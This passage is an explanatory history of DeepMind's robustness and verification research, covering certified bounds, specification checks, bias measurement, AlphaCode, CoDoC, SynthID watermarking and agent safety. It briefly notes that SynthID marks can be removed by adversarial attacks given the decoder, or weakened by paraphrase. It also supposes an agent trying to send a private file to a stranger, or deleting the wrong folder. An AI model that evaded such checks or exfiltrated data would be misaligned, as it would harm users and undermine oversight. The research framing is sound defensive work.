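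At a score of 73.71%, attacks still succeed on about a quarter of the images, and 100% may never be the right target. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with model and data set size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the allowed changes produce images that fool people too. For those images, the rule that the label must stay the same is wrong, and more training cannot fix that.

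### Proofs for ordinary networks

All these scores depend on the attacks used, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that certified training had not yet produced guaranteed scores as high. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues returned to the aim of the team's 2018 dual method, which was to verify networks that had not been trained with verification in mind. One reason was that engineers cannot easily change how a large production model is trained.

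They used a semidefinite relaxation, which other researchers had already applied to very small networks. Its advantage shows in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Let

a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(a1) and h2 = ReLU(a2).

The largest possible value of h1 + h2 is 2. IBP bounds each term by 2, so its bound on the sum is 4. A linear relaxation replaces the graph of the ReLU with a triangle around it, whose upper edge here is h = (a + 2)/2. Adding the two upper edges gives x1 + 2, so the linear bound is 3.

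The semidefinite method starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, and h(h − a) = 0.

The last condition means that h is either 0 or a, and is equivalent to (h − a/2)² = a²/4. Since a1² + a2² equals 2x1² + 2x2², which is at most 4, the squares of h1 − a1/2 and h2 − a2/2 add up to at most 1. The sum of h1 − a1/2 and h2 − a2/2 is therefore at most √2. The rest of h1 + h2 is a1/2 + a2/2, which equals x1 and is at most 1. So h1 + h2 is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This bound is closer to the true maximum because the method uses the squares of both values together, while the linear method bounds each ReLU separately.

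In a larger network, the solver uses a matrix whose entries are unknowns standing for the products of every pair of activations (the values inside the network). Requiring these entries to be products of actual numbers would make the problem intractable, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of activations, when computed from the matrix, is never negative.

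Memory was the obstacle, because n activations have about n² pairwise products and the memory that standard solvers need grows as n⁴. For a network with 10,000 activations, they would need about 10 petabytes.

Dathathri and colleagues avoided this by solving the dual problem, as the 2018 method did. To improve the bound, they needed the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix and its eigenvector. A standard procedure, the Lanczos algorithm, can estimate both by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. For a neural network, each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the layers. The solver never has to store the matrix during the search, so memory grows in proportion to n. Because Lanczos is approximate, the researchers computed the final bound with an exact method.

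They tested the verifier on 500 pictures from each data set. The table shows the share of pictures that a network still classified correctly under a PGD attack, and the share for which each method proved that no allowed change could cause an error.

| Network | Data set and allowed change | Under attack | Proved, linear method | Proved, semidefinite method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, adversarial training | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
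| Smaller, mixed training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| Larger, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

The MNIST result is the clearest success, since the linear method could prove almost nothing about a network that was very robust. In the last row, the gap between proof and attack was 31 points for a network with only 2 million parameters, compared with 13 for the smaller network on the same data set. The gap grew further with size in preliminary experiments, so saving memory had not solved the problem of scale. A single case could also take three hours on a graphics processor. Dathathri and colleagues accepted that the method could not handle state-of-the-art models and suggested applying it to smaller ones in safety-critical jobs, such as learned controllers running on embedded hardware.

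Dvijotham gave a talk on verification at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2021. The abstract, *Neural Network Verification*, describes joint work with "several members of the Robust and Verified AI team at DeepMind", so the name was still in use about four years after Kohli arrived. The abstract promises proofs about networks "previously considered out of reach", but lists verification that is both tight and scalable as a continuing challenge.

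### Energy, typos and synonyms

In a talk given after OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020, team member Chongli Qin called the team's general approach "specification-driven machine learning". She said that a model can learn false patterns from limited data, so developers should enforce the properties they need whether or not the data contains them. Her examples included obeying the laws of physics and protecting the privacy of people in the training data.

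The physics example came from her own research. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum with friction, one small time step ahead. Such a pendulum can only lose energy. Its energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height, l the length and ω the angular velocity. The specification was that the predicted next state must never have more energy than the current one. Most verifiers of the time could handle only properties that were linear in the network's outputs, and this one contains a square. The researchers' solution was to enclose the non-linear property in a convex set, a shape without dents, over which an optimiser can reliably find the worst case.

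They proved the property for 70.00% of test points, in each case for every state within a distance of 0.02. Because a pendulum has few variables, they could also check a grid of 239,000 points, which put the true figure at 73.98%. The guarantee covered only a single prediction step from states near the test points. It also concerned energy, not accuracy, so a network that always predicted a pendulum hanging at rest would satisfy the specification everywhere.

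The property was still informative about networks trained to predict the motion. The researchers compared two networks with similar accuracy on ordinary tests, one of which they had trained with an extra penalty for breaking the energy rule. At a larger distance of 0.06, they could prove the property at nearly twice as many points for this network as for the other. Over 200 steps, its simulated pendulum followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the other network's pendulum kept swinging.

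The same paper covered a property based on the meaning of labels. A self-driving car may be able to tolerate a vision system that mistakes a dog for a cat, but not one that mistakes a tree for another car. For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used a dictionary-like database to measure the distance between labels, and proved limits on how far the predicted label could be from the correct one on average. For pixel changes of up to 6/255, the share of images for which they proved the limit held was within one percentage point of the share for which attacks failed to break it.

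Text needed a different description of the allowed inputs, because a writer changes text by replacing whole letters and words rather than by adjusting them by small amounts. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative and sort news articles by topic. A network represents each word or character as a list of numbers. An interval around every number would allow every word to change at once, which is far too much. The researchers instead took the original sentence and each version with one substitution as the corners of a shape. Stretching the shape threefold away from the original gives a region that contains every sentence with up to three substitutions. They passed the corners through the first layer and used IBP for the remaining layers.

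For film reviews, a typo meant replacing a character with an adjacent one on an American keyboard. Three typos allow up to 1.4 million versions of a single review, few enough to check one by one. The table shows accuracy with up to three typos.

| Training | Unaltered reviews | Under attack | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
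| Verifiable, with IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Verifiable training was more robust than adversarial training when the researchers checked every altered version of each review, although adversarial training had looked slightly better when tested with an attack. The attack had missed cases such as "you've seen them a million times", which a classifier correctly marked as negative until "seen" was changed to "sern". IBP could verify a similar share of reviews to the exhaustive check, using only two passes through the network per review. For synonyms, which give an attack fewer versions to miss, verifiable training had a much smaller advantage, at 76.5% against 74.6%, and adversarial training was more accurate on unaltered reviews.

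The guarantee was that a classifier would label a particular review correctly whichever of the listed substitutions someone made. It did not cover missing letters, added words or paraphrases, and it depended on the quality of the list, which gave "aloud" as a synonym for "loudly" and so allowed the phrase "fail aloud in execution". The classifiers were shallow convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to be looser in deeper networks, and they left self-attention, which is central to modern language models, for future work.

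### Measuring bias in language models

Two months later, some of the same researchers turned to language models themselves, this time without attempting a proof. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 the opening words "My friend is a baker, and we" and collected 1,000 continuations. They did the same for an accountant. A separate program scored how positive each continuation was, and the baker's scores tended to be higher.

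To put a number on the difference, let S(x) be the sentiment score, between 0 and 1, of a random continuation of the prompt x, and let x′ be the same prompt with the occupation changed. The bias is

W = average over τ from 0 to 1 of | P(S(x) > τ) − P(S(x′) > τ) |.

For each cut-off τ, the formula compares how often the two sets of continuations score above it. Identical distributions give 0, and the baker and the accountant gave 0.13. The specification required W to stay below a chosen limit for every pair of occupations, countries or names on a list.

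Generating enough text to calculate W at every training step would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead trained their own models, about half the size of GPT-2, to have similar internal activations for both versions of a prompt. This reduced the measured bias, but if training weights similarity too heavily, a model can learn to ignore the occupation altogether. A second method required similarity only in the part of the activations that predicts sentiment. It also reduced the bias, but its success depended on how well the researchers could isolate that part. Neither method guaranteed anything about untested prompts or text the models had not yet generated. The results also depended on the sentiment scorer, which could itself be biased.

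Qin described a similar compromise for images. A smile detector should not depend on skin tone, but nobody can express a change of skin tone as a limit on each pixel. Researchers used a generative model to produce such changes and trained the detector on the worst of them, which cut the accuracy gap between two groups from 33% to 3.8%. This improvement was again measured rather than proved. Dathathri and colleagues did prove that small changes to a generative model's internal code for a handwritten digit would not distort the picture too much, but that model had only about 10,000 activations.

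Qin told her audience that the team's purpose was to make sure every algorithm DeepMind deployed, or would deploy, went through "certain specification checks". For a language model, such a check could realistically only be a test rather than a proof. GPT-2 had about 750 times as many parameters as the larger image classifier that Dathathri and colleagues had struggled to verify, and a proof about sentiment would also have had to cover the random choice of each word and the second model that scored the result. Qin acknowledged that even for the oldest problem on the team's list, small perturbations to images, nobody had yet found a completely robust classifier.

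## How the team's people and aims moved into other programmes (2021–2026)

DeepMind does not seem to have announced that it was closing the Robust and Verified AI team. Dvijotham used the team's name in his Los Alamos talk in 2021. In 2023, TIME described Kohli as the leader of two DeepMind teams, AI for Science and Responsible and Reliable AI, and reported that the original safety team "later changed its name". By 2026, Google mentioned only one unit when describing his job, AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives. If DeepMind absorbed the team into a larger programme, it probably did so after 2023.

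### A team with many names

A new name is weak evidence of a reorganisation, because Kohli's group often had several names at once. In May 2019, two months after the team's article on "Robust and Verified AI", he gave a talk at the London School of Economics (LSE), *Towards robust and explainable artificial intelligence* (Kohli, 2019). The notice listed him as research lead for "Secure Machine Learning", while the biography underneath called the group "Robust Machine Learning". Two undated profiles have further variants, one on a speaker page for the conference Applied Machine Learning Days and the other on the book website Literal, a much weaker source. The current name comes from Google's author page for Kohli.

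| Date | Name | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after 2017 | Safe and Reliable AI | TIME, looking back in 2023 |
| May 2019 | Secure Machine Learning; Robust Machine Learning | Notice for Kohli's LSE talk |
| 2021 | Robust and Verified AI | Abstract of Dvijotham's Los Alamos talk |
| Undated | Robustness and Reliability | Applied Machine Learning Days |
| Undated | Robust and Reliable AI | Literal |
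| 2023 | Responsible and Reliable AI | TIME |
| 2026 | AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives | Google's author page |

The group's names up to 2023 all describe much the same subject, and Kohli led it throughout. The 2026 name is much broader. Google lists the unit's fields as biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and doesn't mention safety or reliability. But Kohli's Google Research profile credits the unit with SynthID, a watermarking system that several people from the robustness work helped to build, and the unit has advertised for researchers on agent safety. DeepMind most likely moved the team's people and projects into the "Strategic Initiatives" part of the unit, though no source directly confirms this, and a reliability team may still exist inside the unit.

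Kohli's own job had been widening for years. The LSE notice gives his first title as head of research for DeepMind's science team, so by 2019 he was running the science programme alongside the safety team. He still led both in 2023. He refused to pick a favourite, but TIME's profile noted that his eyes lit up when he discussed the science. The science team's best-known system was AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and had been used by more than a million researchers. By 2026 he was a vice president at DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Google Cloud, Google's computing services business.

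### AlphaCode

Five of the seven people on the March 2019 member list later worked on at least one of three projects: AlphaCode, which writes computer programs; CoDoC, which decides when a medical AI should defer to a clinician; and SynthID. The exceptions were Jonathan Uesato and Chongli Qin.

The first of these programmes was AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Each contest problem is a page of ordinary prose, and solutions are checked against hidden tests. AlphaCode generated a large number of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest, and submitted at most ten. In simulations of ten contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, its average ranking was in the top 54.3%, close to the median competitor.

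Po-Sen Huang and Sven Gowal worked on analysing the AlphaCode model, and Kohli was one of the project's three advisers. Its leaders were not on the 2019 list, so AlphaCode was a project that team members joined rather than a continuation of the team. Google now credits it to Kohli's unit, however.

One part of the AlphaCode project closely resembled the team's earlier work on weak attacks, because a program can look correct under weak tests just as a classifier can look robust under a weak attack. In existing collections of programming problems, 30% to 60% of the solutions that passed every test were wrong, because there were too few tests. Li and colleagues generated more tests and reduced this false positive rate to 4%. AlphaCode's evaluation still relied on testing and did not include proofs that its programs were correct.

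Uesato also moved towards language models. He and Huang co-wrote *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (2021), which Li and colleagues cite for the danger that coding tools will help people write malicious software.

### When to defer to a clinician

Dvijotham, Robert Stanforth and Kohli worked on the CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) study, which *Nature Medicine* published in July 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, an earlier version of the study by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, lists Dvijotham at Google and Stanforth at DeepMind. Dvijotham had probably left DeepMind for another part of Google by then, at least several months before the two companies' AI groups merged in April 2023.

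CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence that disease is present, on a scale from 0 to 1; the clinician's opinion; and the true answer, for instance from a biopsy. It never needs the medical image. A few hundred cases are typically enough for it to learn at which confidence scores the AI is more accurate than the clinician. It then typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and passes the cases in between to a clinician.

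The researchers compared CoDoC with the standard procedure in a UK breast cancer screening programme, where two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% while missing the same proportion of cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

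All these results came from historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil described the work as theoretical and said hospitals would still have to find out how clinicians behave when working with such a system. A clinician who knows that the AI has already taken the easy cases might read the rest differently.

CoDoC also addresses a different kind of reliability from the team's earlier proofs, improving average results on cases similar to those it learned from. A deferral system that relies on extreme scores would probably have accepted the answer of the classifier that labelled a sloth as a race car. Deliberate attacks are a less obvious worry in a screening clinic than new equipment or a different group of patients. The study found that the gains held across several clinical settings and types of image, but the system could still accept a confident error outside that range.

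Other members of the robustness group also turned to medicine. Google Research's list of Sven Gowal's publications includes a 2024 study that added generated images to the training data for classifiers of tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin conditions. This made diagnoses more accurate for underrepresented groups, especially when the images differed from those in training. Gowal and Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi had used the same basic idea in 2021 to make image classifiers more robust.

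### Watermarks that survive editing

Of the later projects, SynthID follows most directly from the robustness research. It hides a mark in AI-generated content that software can later detect. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) announced the launch of a version for images in August 2023. Gowal and Kohli led the project, and Rebuffi was one of the main contributors.

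The technical account came two years later, from Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, with Gowal as lead and Kohli as last author. The system consists of two networks. An encoder f makes a slight change to a picture x, and a decoder g judges whether a picture carries the mark. In between, someone may crop, compress or recolour the picture, an edit written as τ. Training looks for

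min over f and g of E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ],

where E is the average over pictures and edits, and f(x) must stay within a small perceptual distance ε of x. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms.

In effect, SynthID's encoder marks a picture by making an adversarial example for its own decoder. The decoder must still recognise the mark after the picture is edited. For ordinary edits, it may be enough to train for good average performance across edits. To withstand someone who is trying to remove or forge the mark, training would have to target the worst-case edit instead, as in the robust training that the team studied from 2018.

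Gowal and colleagues describe this worst-case version as "largely unsolved". They settled for making attacks difficult for someone who has limited computing power and can query the system but not inspect it. Google can impose those limits because it keeps the networks private. Anyone with a copy of the decoder could use standard adversarial attacks to remove the mark. Releasing the encoder also has lasting consequences, because Google can update the decoder at any time but cannot recall pictures that already carry an older mark.

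The results are very strong for ordinary edits. The researchers tested SynthID-O, a version available to outside partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the most severe edits.

| Edits | SynthID-O | Next-best system |
|---|---|---|
| Random strength, all kinds | 99.98% detected | 90.62% detected |
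| Most severe setting, all kinds | 99.72% detected | 83.37% detected |
| Most severe setting, combined edits | 98.06% detected | 55.96% detected |

"Most severe" here means the strongest rotation, compression or other edit in a range the researchers had chosen, not the worst change an attacker could find. Earlier defences had also looked strong until someone tailored an attack to them, so these figures are weak evidence of resistance to deliberate removal. False alarms also matter at this scale, because a rate of 0.1% would produce a million of them among a billion unmarked pictures.

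To control false alarms, Gowal and colleagues recommend a statistical guarantee. The system compares a picture's detection score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If none of 9,999 unmarked pictures scores as high as the one being tested, p is 1 in 10,000. Flagging a picture only when p is at most α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, provided that the unmarked pictures people check resemble those in the sample. This guarantee covers a rate, whereas the team's earlier proofs covered every input in a set. It is also much easier to obtain, because it requires no analysis of the network's internal workings.

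By October 2025 Google had used Google DeepMind's SynthID to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. People can now check for these marks through Gemini, Search and Chrome. SynthID has been used on a much larger scale than the verification research, which had been applied only to small networks by 2020.

The text version has closer ties to the old team's work on language. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) names Sumanth Dathathri, who led the 2020 verification paper, and Kohli as the project's leaders. Huang helped start the project and Stanforth gave technical advice. SynthID slightly adjusts the probabilities a language model uses to choose each word or part of a word, leaving a pattern that a detector can look for. There is little room for these adjustments when only one answer is right, as with the capital of France, and thorough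 rewriting or translation can greatly weaken the signal. The guarantees that Huang and his colleagues proved in 2019 covered typos and synonyms but not paraphrases either. The trade publication PPC Land pointed out in 2026 that, in any medium, failing to find a mark does not show that a person made the content, because it may have come from a system that does not use SynthID.

### Dvijotham's return and the safety of agents

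According to his MATS biography, Dvijotham left Google for ServiceNow, a business software company, where he founded the AI security research team. His research there led to the framework the company uses to test the security of its AI. The biography gives no dates, but he was still writing for Google DeepMind in July 2023, so he probably left after that. By 2026 he was back at DeepMind as a senior staff research scientist, leading work on secure and trustworthy AI agents.

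DeepMind was recruiting for very similar work in Kohli's unit. An undated advertisement from about 2025, *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety*, offered a post in Strategic Initiatives to make agents "reliable, secure and trustworthy". Such agents can read private data, use other companies' applications, and write and run code. The advertisement does not mention Dvijotham, so a link between his group and the post is only a reasonable guess.

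The job still involves preventing failures before deployment, but proof is a much smaller part of it. Experience with formal methods is listed only as an optional advantage, alongside compilers and private storage. Some use of formal methods is realistic because the job covers the systems around agents as well as the models inside them. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never try to send a private file to a stranger. But a conventional program that checks each outgoing message could block the attempt, and engineers know much more about verifying such programs.

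### Proofs about code

In June 2026 Google was also advertising a DeepMind post, *Research Scientist, Verified Code Generation, DeepMind* (2026), to build AI systems that prove code correct, safe and secure in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The advertisement listed abstract interpretation, the general method behind the team's interval bounds, among the areas of experience that would qualify an applicant. Google credits Kohli's unit with AlphaProof, which found Lean proofs for three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the advertisement does not name the hiring unit, and the post may belong elsewhere in DeepMind.

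Proofs about code are very different from proofs about neural networks. Li and colleagues gave the example of sorting, where it is usually easier to prove that an algorithm works than that a network will sort numbers correctly in all cases. One such algorithm sorts a list by inserting one item at a time into its proper place. An empty list is already in order, and each insertion keeps the list in order and loses nothing, so the program is correct for lists of every length. This argument works because each step of the program has a purpose that a person can state.

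A trained network has no such steps to reason about. The sorting proof covers every list, but proofs like the team's cover only a chosen range of inputs and generally have to be redone when the network is retrained.

If an AI system writes both a program and its proof, nobody has to verify the AI system, because Lean checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid. The team had relied on the same principle when it used a second network to help its dual verifier. Generating verified code avoids the obstacle of network size, though someone still has to specify what the program should do. The AI system's own behaviour also remains unproven, so an agent could write a correct program for deleting files and then run it on the wrong folder.
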